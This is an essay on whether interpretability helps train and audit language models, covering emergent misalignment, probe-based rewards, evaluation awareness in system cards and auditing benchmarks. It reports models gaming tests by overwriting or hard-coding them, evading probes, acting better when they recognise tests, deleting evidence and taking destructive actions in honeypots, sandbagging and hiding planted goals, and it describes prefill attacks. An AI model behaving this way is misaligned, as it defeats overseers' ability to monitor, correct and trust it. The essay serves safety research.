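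Long written reasoning changes what an explanation must cover, even when the network's design stays the same. An answer may depend on hundreds of sentences the model wrote earlier, and a circuit for producing the next token explains only one small step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes probes that predict which reasoning steps matter. The probes were less accurate on another reasoning model, even after researchers aligned the two models' activations, but the drop was smaller when both models came from the DeepSeek family. The paper cautions that the alignment may have missed the relevant directions, so the models could be more alike than the scores suggest.

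Agents add another difficulty, because a model that declines a request in words may still take the action by calling a tool. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) mapped a safety direction from smaller models to larger ones of the same family, including one with 70 billion parameters. The transferred direction reduced unsafe tool calls in two of the three larger models. The third had made no such calls during tuning, so there was nothing to reduce. Transferred directions had no consistent advantage over directions built in the larger model, and the size of the effect depended heavily on which AI judge scored the answers.

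Bonás and colleagues tested the larger models only on single proposed actions, and ran longer tasks, in which the model acts and sees the result, only on the smaller ones. An agent that works for hours also relies on notes, files and the output of other programs, so part of the cause of a failure may lie outside the network. A circuit found in an earlier model would not describe that part, even if the new model contained an exact copy of the circuit.

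## Whether understanding leads to better choices in training

Developers can seldom repair a model by editing its circuits, but each time they train one, they choose its data, its objective (what training rewards) and the training method. An explanation that doesn't lead to a repair might still show them which of these to change, and that lesson could still apply to later models with different circuits.

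### A two-part test

A case supports this claim only if it meets two conditions. First, the explanation must come before the choice, because researchers often work out why a method succeeds after they have adopted it. Google trained Gemma 2 on examples of refusals before anyone found the features for known and unknown names, so that discovery could not have informed the decision. Second, behavioural evidence alone, such as the model's answers, written reasoning and test scores, would not have led to the same choice. Developers can also read the training data.

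Both checks involve some guesswork. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* shows why it can be unclear whether an explanation came before a training method. Reward hacking means earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. The paper adds a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on the prompt close to those of the original model but doesn't apply to its answers. Cheating stayed under 3 per cent on three tasks where ordinary training could push it to 100 per cent. The paper then presents two mechanistic studies, which suggest that cheating depends on changes in how the model represents the prompt. Judging by that order, the explanation came after the method. But the researchers began by asking whether constraining how the model represents the task could prevent cheating, so a hunch about internals may have guided them before they had an explanation.

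The second check requires guessing what a competent team would have done without looking inside the model. Google DeepMind warns that "just get better data" is an extremely strong baseline for any use of model internals in training.

### Architecture

People sometimes credit interpretability with influencing Mamba, a state-space model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. Their paper does cite the 2022 work on induction heads. It uses two artificial tasks to show a weakness of earlier state-space models and to motivate Mamba's main change, which makes what the model keeps in its running summary depend on each token. One task is selective copying, adapted from an older memory test. The other, called "induction heads", requires the model to recall what followed a particular token earlier in the text.

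The explanation of induction heads came first and supplied a test of behaviour. The test checks whether a model can do what induction heads do, and Mamba, which has no attention heads, has to do it in another way. Selective copying, a test that doesn't depend on interpretability, exposes much the same weakness. The Mamba paper supports the modest claim that interpretability contributed one of the benchmarks behind the design, but gives no reason to think Gu and Dao would have built something else without it.

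Representation fine-tuning, which trains small edits to a model's activations, is a better example. Orgad and colleagues write that interpretability findings inspired it. One version, LoReFT, beat the more common LoRA but did not beat prompting in AxBench. Researchers who looked only at a model's answers would probably not have thought to edit its activations. But engineers try many lightweight fine-tuning methods and might have found this one by trial and error.

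### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Suppose developers want a model to recognise complete loan applications, but in the training set every complete application is long and every incomplete one is short. The model can learn to judge completeness or length, and either rule fits the data perfectly. Filtering the training set can't help, because no example in it distinguishes the two rules.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, was designed for situations like this. Researchers look for directions in the model's activations, interpret them, and pick out the ones that represent the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning they remove each such direction *u* (scaled to length 1) from every activation *h*:

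*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*) *u*

If *u* represents length, the model can no longer use it to solve the task, which leaves completeness as the easier rule to learn.

Concept ablation always passes the first check, because someone has to identify the concept before removing it. The second is harder to pass, because a developer could try the trained model on a long but incomplete application, notice the mistake, and add similar examples to the training set. Concept ablation has an advantage only where such examples are hard to find or write. Google DeepMind suggests one such case, a model that behaves well in training but differently in real use. Developers can't easily collect training examples of how a model behaves outside training.

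Neel Nanda, a co-author of the concept ablation study, defended this kind of research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He wrote that the method "seems to somewhat work", and suggested that it might work because training tends to find the easiest solution. If the model has an acceptable alternative to breaking the intervention, the intervention only has to be harder to break than the alternative is to learn. Without such an alternative, the intervention has to be very robust. Google DeepMind likewise expects enough training pressure to break any such method, and is most hopeful about uses that shift a model from one solution to another.

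### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad misbehavior caused by bad training data in a narrow area.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

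To find out why, the team used an SAE with 2.1 million features. They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after the bad fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much more active they had become. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, is active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

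They propose that a model learns many characters from its pre-training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters most likely to give it, which also behave badly elsewhere. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in well-behaved models and brought misaligned ones back to near their original rates. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. A developer could train a new model without such documents and check whether it is harder to corrupt.

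The most effective remedy depended little on this analysis. The OpenAI team took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, in 35 steps of four examples each. Misalignment fell to 0.1 per cent, which was a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Anyone who saw the model misbehave would have tried good examples, so the remedy fails the second check. Part of the explanation was also available without an SAE, since reasoning models trained to give bad answers sometimes wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" character.

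The features were more useful for judging data. When models were trained on mixtures of good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once about 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, or 75 per cent of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, a level at which the standard evaluation still found no misalignment. A developer relying on that evaluation would have accepted the dataset, but might have inspected it again after seeing the change in the feature.

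This comes close to supporting the claim, but nobody in the study rejected a dataset because of the feature. It is also unclear whether they should have, since 5 per cent of bad data may have done no harm. Another of the team's models provides stronger evidence. It had learned to cheat on coding problems during training, and it too scored zero on the misalignment evaluation while the feature became more active. Other tests showed that this model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, so the increase in the feature's activity correctly indicated a problem. But those tests were behavioural, so a wider set of behavioural tests would also have revealed the problem.

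Wang and colleagues say the SAE helped them make progress faster than simpler ways of studying representations. They add that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew about the misbehaviour and could easily reproduce and grade it. But when they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A developer who suspected nothing could in principle have become suspicious from reading that list.

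### The same idea in words

Preventative steering, another way to use persona directions, adds the direction for a bad trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards. Because the direction already supplies the trait during training, the weights need to change less to produce it.

Inoculation prompting does something very similar without access to internals. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour, then remove the instruction when the model is deployed. The model learns to misbehave when told to, which is less of a problem than misbehaving unprompted. Early behavioural experiments pointed towards this method. Betley and colleagues found that models did not become broadly misaligned if the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Anthropic researchers later used inoculation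 prompts to stop a model that had learned to cheat from becoming misaligned in other ways. The prompts have prevented the cheating itself less reliably, and results have varied a lot between runs.

Observing models' behavior led to much the same remedy as using persona directions. An internal method would have to do better in cases where no instruction describes the trait accurately, or where prompting works only on some runs.

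### Deciding what to filter

Data filtering is the obvious alternative to all these methods, but someone has to decide what to filter, and a model's internals can help with that too. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, studied a fault in OLMo 2 7B, an open model. During preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, OLMo began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. According to Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, probes identified the responsible examples, and retraining without them reduced the behaviour significantly.

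Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* tries to predict, before training, which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen or suppress, and to trace them to particular examples so that developers can change the data first. According to Ai2, which makes the OLMo models, Goodfire tested the approach on a known regression and on changes in behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a related method for data that looks harmless. They average a base model's internal representations of the data, add the average to the model's activations while it answers questions, and look for biases in the answers.

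In each case the internal measurement comes before the decision about the data. Whether it changes that decision depends on what a language model would flag by reading the same examples. Reading might well be enough to catch a known fault that is visible in the text, such as compliance with harmful requests. The internal methods are more useful for catching unexpected changes and problems in data that looks harmless.

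These are probably the most practical examples of a model's internals guiding a choice in training, but they involve little explanation. The methods measure how data affects the model's representations, and a developer can act on the measurement without knowing how those representations produce an answer.

### Internal features as rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, went further and made probes part of the training objective. The aim was to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B, which is hard to do with ordinary reinforcement learning because somebody has to check each claim. The team, from Goodfire, proceeded in four steps:

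1. Gemma wrote long answers to questions that call for many facts. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the claims with web search.
2. Probes learned from Gemma's activations to find factual claims and to estimate whether each was false.
3. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma chose in a separate context whether to keep, withdraw or correct it.
4. Two more probes scored the withdrawals and corrections. Training rewarded Gemma with that score, multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance so that the model couldn't earn a reward with odd text.

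With all the probes running, hallucinations fell by 58 per cent. Only 10 points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 from inserting them while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the untrained model's hallucinations fell by around 31 per cent, so much of the gain doesn't depend on the new training method.

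The side effects were small. Scores on most standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, though the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer (63.4, compared with 63.6 before training), so it had not just become vaguer.

The probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, while checking the text using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000. The team also used the probes to pick the best of 256 attempts, and this did nearly 15 percentage points better than picking by Gemma's own ratings of its corrections on a scale of 1 to 10. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about the quality of a correction that its written ratings did not, which is a good reason to think that behavioural evidence alone would not have led to this method. A closer alternative to the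 probes would be a small separate model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts from the text, but the paper's main text doesn't test one.

This method counts as a deferred payoff if it drew on earlier explanations of models. Prasad and colleagues don't cite the study that found the features for known and unknown names. They do use questions from a 2025 paper on detecting invented names and facts in long answers, and Obeso, Ferrando and Nanda worked on both that paper and the earlier study. These three researchers connect the projects, but the citations don't show that the older explanation shaped the newer method.

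Goodfire's own account, *Features as Rewards*, refers instead to a 2024 paper led by Hadas Orgad, who later led *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. The paper found that a model's internals carry signals about its errors that it doesn't properly use in its answers. That finding came before Goodfire's project and gave people a reason to try probes as a reward. But it concerns what activations contain and doesn't explain why the model fails to use the information. Goodfire lists three possible reasons without choosing between them, one being that the model is unsure whether the user wants facts or fiction. The project is therefore fair evidence that studying internals can help with training a year or two later, but only weak evidence that mechanistic explanations do.

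### How training can destroy the signal

Many safety researchers warn against rewarding a model based on a probe's readings. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes two such warnings, one from Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2022 and one from Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 called the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique". They worry about the ceiling that one of Gao's readers described, and experiments have now examined when models reach it.

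The danger depends partly on how the probe enters training. If developers add the probe's score to the quantity that training minimises, the calculation that updates the weights also works out how to change the activations so that the score falls. Reinforcement learning is less direct. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the update to the weights θ is proportional to

*A*(*y*) ∇_θ log π_θ(*y* | *x*)

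where π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to that answer and *A*(*y*) says how much better than average its reward was. The probe affects only the number *A*(*y*). *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, proves that an update like this never pushes a model directly towards producing the same text with different activations. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 review, sets out the proof and its limits.

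A model can still evade the probe in two ways. It may learn to write bad answers that the probe misreads, or its activations may shift as a side effect of other changes. Researchers separate the two by running the same text through the model as it was before training and as it is afterwards. If *p* is the probe's score and *a*(*y*) stands for the activations on text *y*, the drift is

*p*(*a*_after(*y*)) − *p*(*a*_before(*y*))

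A negative drift means that the probe has become less suspicious of identical text.

Four sets of experiments gave rather different results. They come from *Features as Rewards*, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2025 study by Gupta and Jenner, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* by Wong, Engels and Nanda (November 2026).

| Experiment | What earned a high reward | What happened to the probe |
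|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Jenner | Harmful answers that got past the probe | The model evaded it, and about 30 per cent of the effect remained on identical text |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Passing a coding test, most easily by hard-coding the expected result | General deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance |
| Prasad and colleagues | Withdrawing or correcting false claims | It worked equally well on the activations of the original and the trained model |
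| Wong and colleagues | Passing coding tests, honestly or by overwriting them | Most runs cheated despite the penalty, with a drift of −0.24 |

According to the July review, much of the difference comes from how easily a model can earn the reward honestly. Gupta and Jenner's model had no honest way to do well, because it was rewarded for the same behaviour the probe detected. Gemma could easily earn its reward honestly, by stating the facts it knew and admitting ignorance of the rest. This fits Nanda's point about the path of least resistance.

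Wong and colleagues provide further support. They trained Qwen3-4B on difficult programming problems, with ten runs for each method. A solution that passed the tests earned 3 points and code that ran earned 0.5, but the model could also get the full reward by overwriting the tests. The team then simulated a monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time and made mistakes at random. Against this monitor, cheating earned about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Monitors like this did as well as or better than real probes and AI judges that had been at least as accurate before training. The errors of a real monitor follow patterns, and the model learned to exploit them, so a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work during training.

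Adding easier problems to the training set also reduced cheating, with or without a monitor, perhaps because the model could then get more reward without cheating. Developers can make this change without examining the model's activations.

The two coding studies differ on how a probe penalty affects activations. Taufeeque and colleagues found that activations drifted during ordinary training with no probe in the reward, and that adding a probe did not increase the drift. Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty was enough to teach the model to shift its representations, but only after the model had learned to cheat by exploiting the probe's existing mistakes.

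Some drift may reflect a change in what the model treats as acceptable. In the tests by Taufeeque and colleagues, 10 to 40 per cent of answers endorsed hard-coding before training, and 45 to 65 per cent did afterwards. A deception probe could stop responding because the model no longer represents hard-coding as dishonest. The auditor would then lose the warning, just as if the model were hiding its deception. A new probe trained on examples of hard-coding still detected it perfectly, which helps an auditor who already knows what to look for.

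Another result shows that training can appear to succeed, judging by the rate of cheating, while the probe's signal is being lost. Wong and colleagues built a more specific probe from three runs in which the model had learned to cheat. When they repeated those runs with a penalty from this probe, the model didn't learn to cheat and the probe's readings didn't drift. On seven new runs, the probe also suppressed cheating, but its readings drifted by −0.32, as badly as with the weaker probes.

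To guard against drift, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's answers, so changes in the trained model's activations could not affect the reward. The trained model could still have learned wording that misled the frozen copy, which is why the team also rewarded legibility and relevance. Byrnes accepts the warnings for straightforward training of language models, but defends a brain-like design in which the reward does not directly change the beliefs that the interpretability system reads. He notes that even with this design, a system that stumbled on a deception its detector missed would learn to repeat it.

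Using a probe in training sometimes isn't worth the risk. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* studied cheating that anyone can confirm from the output. The cheating that emerged was mostly crude and obvious. Subtle cheating, where a probe would help most, hardly ever appeared during training, so there was little of it to penalise.

The July review quotes the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo on where the red line should be. He would let developers train on some measures of alignment if they keep different kinds of measures for checking the result. Nanda worries most about retraining a probe every hundred steps or so, since this could leave a model with no representations that any probe can read. If the probe is frozen instead, developers can probably train a new one afterwards.

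A reader of Nanda's post doubted that developers could rely on internals as a fallback. If developers train on behaviour, they can check the written reasoning, and if that fails they can check the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they may just have hidden it, and they have no further check to use. Nanda replied that internals are not a single signal, and that one kind of probe may keep working after another fails. The experiments support this, at least for known kinds of cheating. His post had also said that he knew of no lie detector he trusted, and that it was not yet settled whether interpretability is useful for auditing. Developers would therefore lose less by spoiling the signal, because it isn't yet worth much.

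## Whether looking inside finds failures that simpler methods miss

Looking inside a model is worth an auditor's effort only if it exposes failures missed by simpler checks, such as testing the model's answers or reading its written reasoning. Researchers call these checks black-box methods because they use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods read or change its activations.

### How a model can pass a test it should fail

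A behavioural test covers only the prompts somebody thought to try. A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase or date. A model with a hidden goal may reveal it in very few answers and deny having it. A model that recognises when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better in tests than elsewhere.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that secretly favoured one party. Five black-box techniques detected the loyalty only when the auditors knew whom the model served. Knowing what condition activated the loyalty wasn't enough. Knowing the name also helped less than this suggests, because one comparison model without the loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of the checked conversations. The paper shows that black-box techniques can miss a secret loyalty, but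 it doesn't show that a white-box tool would detect it.

More capable models may widen the gap, because they are better at recognising tests and may write down less of their reasoning. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra (a published report on the model's abilities and risks), OpenAI reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its awareness of being tested limited what the alignment tests could show. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the news site Transformer that being able to monitor written reasoning "has no good substitute now". Developers can make tests more realistic, but Google DeepMind expects that models will eventually recognise those too.

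If simpler methods get worse, researchers will still be able to examine a model's activations. But a more capable model may be harder to interpret, or may have learned during training to hide information from probes. Barez and colleagues distrust behavioural tests for deception, but they also consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can handle deception.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known evidence for white-box auditing comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025). One of its tests used 100 honeypots, invented situations where a model could get away with something unethical. In one, the model could delete evidence against itself during a maintenance window when the system kept no log. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in over 80 per cent of them it remarked that the situation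 looked like a test.

The perfect score could mean that the model had improved, that it had learned to recognise honeypots, or both. According to Fortune (2025), outside testers at Apollo Research also could not rule out that evaluation awareness was partly responsible for the low deception rates they measured.

To find out how much awareness mattered, Anthropic's researchers looked for SAE features that had become more active on tests of misalignment between an earlier training snapshot and the final model. They picked four, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". They added six features found in other ways, including one labelled "living in a simulation or dream". They also made four steering vectors from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations on "The following is a real scenario"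 from those on "The following is a fictional scenario". Then they subtracted each of the 14 directions from the model's activations at every token and repeated the tests.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves | Highest rate with a direction subtracted | Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
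| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, steering in every direction made the model mention tests less often, and some directions also made it misbehave. The most effective of the 14 directions gave a misalignment rate of 8 per cent, which is usually summarised as the model's hidden rate. Most of the others gave between 0 and 5 per cent. The results are good evidence that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. They are poor evidence of how often it would misbehave in real use, because the rate varied with the direction and the researchers had tuned the steering strengths to make effects visible.

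Strong steering can disrupt a model in many ways, so Anthropic also subtracted ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. Subtracting the random features reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and never led to misbehaviour.

A harder objection is that the directions may represent more than awareness of being tested. If the direction for "this is a test" overlaps with one for "behave ethically", subtracting it could make the model behave worse without changing what it believes about the situation. The comparison with random features can't rule this out, because a random feature probably has little to do with ethics. Anthropic replies that the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, and that the SAE features don't appear to encode it either. This reply is more convincing for the pair about real and fictional scenarios than for the "rationalism and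 AI safety" feature, since writing about AI safety often discusses how an AI should behave. Anthropic thinks such an overlap is unlikely but accepts that it can't rule it out.

In one example, a compliance scan was about to reveal that the model had shared company techniques with students. The unaltered model refused to delete the evidence and didn't mention a test. When researchers subtracted a "testing" direction from its activations, the model did its routine work and then deleted the evidence. This suggests that recognising a test can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. However, the steered model showed none of the reasoning that usually comes before misbehaviour in these scenarios. Anthropic suggests that it may have started taking every available action, or that steering may have damaged its reasoning.

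Some of the evidence doesn't depend on steering. The researchers collected 1,000 honeypot responses from the earlier snapshot. Among those that didn't mention a test, activity in the awareness features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance, which supports a weak link between awareness and behaviour.

In 50 longer conversations run by an automated auditor, subtracting some of the directions again made the model behave worse. It mostly went along with harmful instructions and didn't pursue aims of its own. In one conversation, it was managing a mine and kept production at full capacity after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers. Anthropic concluded that the model was fairly well aligned, since even its steered versions did no worse than Sonnet 4.

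White-box work did add something here. Anyone could see that the model recognised tests, because it said so, but its words didn't show how much that mattered. Even so, researchers got some of the way without touching activations. They exaggerated the difference between the scores that the two models give to each possible next token:

*s*_amplified = *s*_new + α(*s*_new − *s*_old)

With α set to 1, Sonnet 4.5 identified honeypots as tests more often and earlier, including in a case where it normally didn't mention being tested. This suggested that the model might recognise tests without saying so, but it couldn't show whether that recognition affected behaviour.

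The case supports pragmatic interpretability more than ambitious interpretability. Anthropic says it doesn't understand the mechanism, and that deception isn't needed to explain the result, since recognising a test might simply remind a model of its principles. Making a steering vector from two sentences takes no knowledge of circuits. Supporters of ambitious interpretability can fairly point out that comparing SAE features across training drew attention to a feature for "fake or suspicious content", which had some of the strongest effects in the longer conversations. SAEs had done worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests, so this is a small deferred payoff for the tool, though nobody used an explanation of an earlier model to get it.

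Studying models deliberately trained to have the problem could help settle the objection about overlapping directions. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a parallel project that trained models to act differently in evaluations. Researchers know how such a model behaves outside tests, so they can check whether steering brings out that behaviour or some other bad behaviour.

### Later system cards

Anthropic has since made white-box checks a regular part of its audits. The contents list of its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes sections on measuring and suppressing the model's unspoken awareness of being tested, and on looking for unspoken thoughts about grading in training transcripts. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of online notes on the card, the model's activations suggested that it suspected it was being tested, without saying so, in about 29 per cent of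 the transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

In the same notes, about 6.5 per cent of individual turns showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8 per cent only in the text, and 0.3 per cent in both. If the white-box labels are right, a monitor that read only the text would have missed about six in seven of the turns with clear signs of awareness. The labels are hard to check, because unspoken awareness leaves nothing in the text to compare them with.

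Anthropic also used SAE features to search for problems during training. *Section 4b* of the notes describes a pipeline that regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which features for reward hacking, deception or distress were active. Even imperfect features are useful here, because people can read the flagged transcripts and discard the false alarms.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. The model's activations indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressions at the time. Behaviour alone may not show whether a model is confused or knowingly doing wrong. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarised the card, highlights the card's finding that in coding environments where models are likely to exploit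 the grader, about 24 per cent of training episodes showed awareness of grading, nearly always unspoken. In 6 per cent of episodes, the model was trying to exploit the grader. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for instance through extra hedging, but not the code.

By November, it had become easier to measure a model's awareness of being tested than to measure how that awareness affected its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test appeared to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and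 32 per cent for Opus 5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and nobody can tell how far to discount the rest of the alignment results without one.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did estimate an effect, using a black-box experiment on Fable 5.2, which shares the system card. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts at a honeypot task, but in 7 per cent after peralice added one line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

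Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the extra line, so its behaviour when it suspects nothing could be worse than the 34 per cent suggests. Telling a model that a situation is real may not convince it. Steering might overcome this limit, because subtracting a direction doesn't require the model to believe the tester. This is a good reason to keep developing the method used on Sonnet 4.5, provided that researchers can deal with overlapping directions.

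Google DeepMind's account of Gemini 3 Pro describes using language models to read transcripts from reinforcement learning and look for anything odd. This turned up evaluation awareness and unusual displays of emotion without using activations. The method can find only what a model writes down, which the Mythos Preview figures suggest may be a small share of what there is to find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

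### Auditing games and benchmarks

System cards describe models whose true failures nobody knows, so researchers also test their tools on models with planted failures.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking as an objective and to conceal it. Four teams investigated without knowing what the objective was, and three found it. Some of the successful solutions relied mainly on searching documents, so the result is weaker evidence for the value of examining activations than for what auditors with generous access can do. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), the black-box method of forcing the model's opening words also recovered partial hints of its objective.

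In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained sleeper agents, models that misbehave only when a trigger appears, and showed that the behaviour can survive safety training. Researchers then found that probes could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. A probe like this is useful for monitoring a model in use because it can warn of misbehaviour when the trigger appears, but it doesn't reveal the trigger to an auditor beforehand. The probe is also only a classifier, so researchers could use it without explaining how the trigger worked.

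Human auditing games are expensive, and nobody can replay one once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and the single model with 56. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess by having them imitate transcripts with the confessions removed. For some models, the training also penalised the original confessions, and this concealed the behaviour better.

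The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The team ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Uses activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing many prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
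| Forced opening words, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| None (ordinary chat) | No | 35.5% |
| The top three tools without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

On the easiest models, those trained on documents and then on cleaned-up transcripts, the five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for ordinary chat. The tools made almost no difference on the models trained on demonstrations and cleaned-up transcripts. On both groups trained with the stronger method of concealment, they did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than ordinary chat. This counts against the argument that examining internals becomes more useful as models get better at hiding things, although a model trained not to confess is only a rough stand-in for a more capable one.

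Google DeepMind values white-box tools because they have different weaknesses from black-box ones, so a tool with a poor average could still find something that every other tool misses. In the benchmark's best example for SAEs, other tools found the behaviour more often. The investigator detected one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs using chat, but in 8 of 16 when guided by SAE features about governance and regulation. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised this to 14, and two of the black-box tools with a helper reached 15. For another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, none of the white-box tools helped. A black-box tool revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models, because these models repeatedly wrote users' messages as if they came from Anthropic.

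The investigator was part of the problem. In a model that cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers, the SAE showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty did more damage, since the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an investigator achieves with it. They expect the way a tool is packaged to matter less as investigators improve. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. A stronger one might get more from noisy white-box evidence, but it would also write better prompts for the black-box tools.

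Black-box methods sometimes fail. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. An auditor would want white-box tools to work in such cases, but that result alone doesn't show that they do.

### Opening words and written reasoning

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) provide strong evidence for prefill attacks, which force a model's opening words. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word. Another followed instructions written in Base64, a code that looks like random letters. The third gave advice suited to a man or a woman while claiming not to know the user's gender.

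A smaller model, acting as the auditor, had to guess each secret with help from one technique at a time. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefill attacks and making the model write the user's next message worked best. With either one, the auditor succeeded over 90 per cent of the time on the coded instructions and the user's gender. SAEs and the logit lens, which reads word predictions from a model's middle layers, did better than reading the exchange alone but worse than those two techniques. Nearly every technique failed on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed it in English, though asking for it in another language helped.

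The white-box tools did worse because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. On everyday questions, where the model had to use the secret, information from the activations helped the auditor much more. A white-box auditor therefore still has to find prompts that make the model use the secret, which is also most of the work in a black-box audit.

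Outsiders can also use prefill attacks only where a company lets them force the start of a model's answer. *Spilling the Beans* noted in late 2025 that, of the companies whose models it tested, only Anthropic allowed this.

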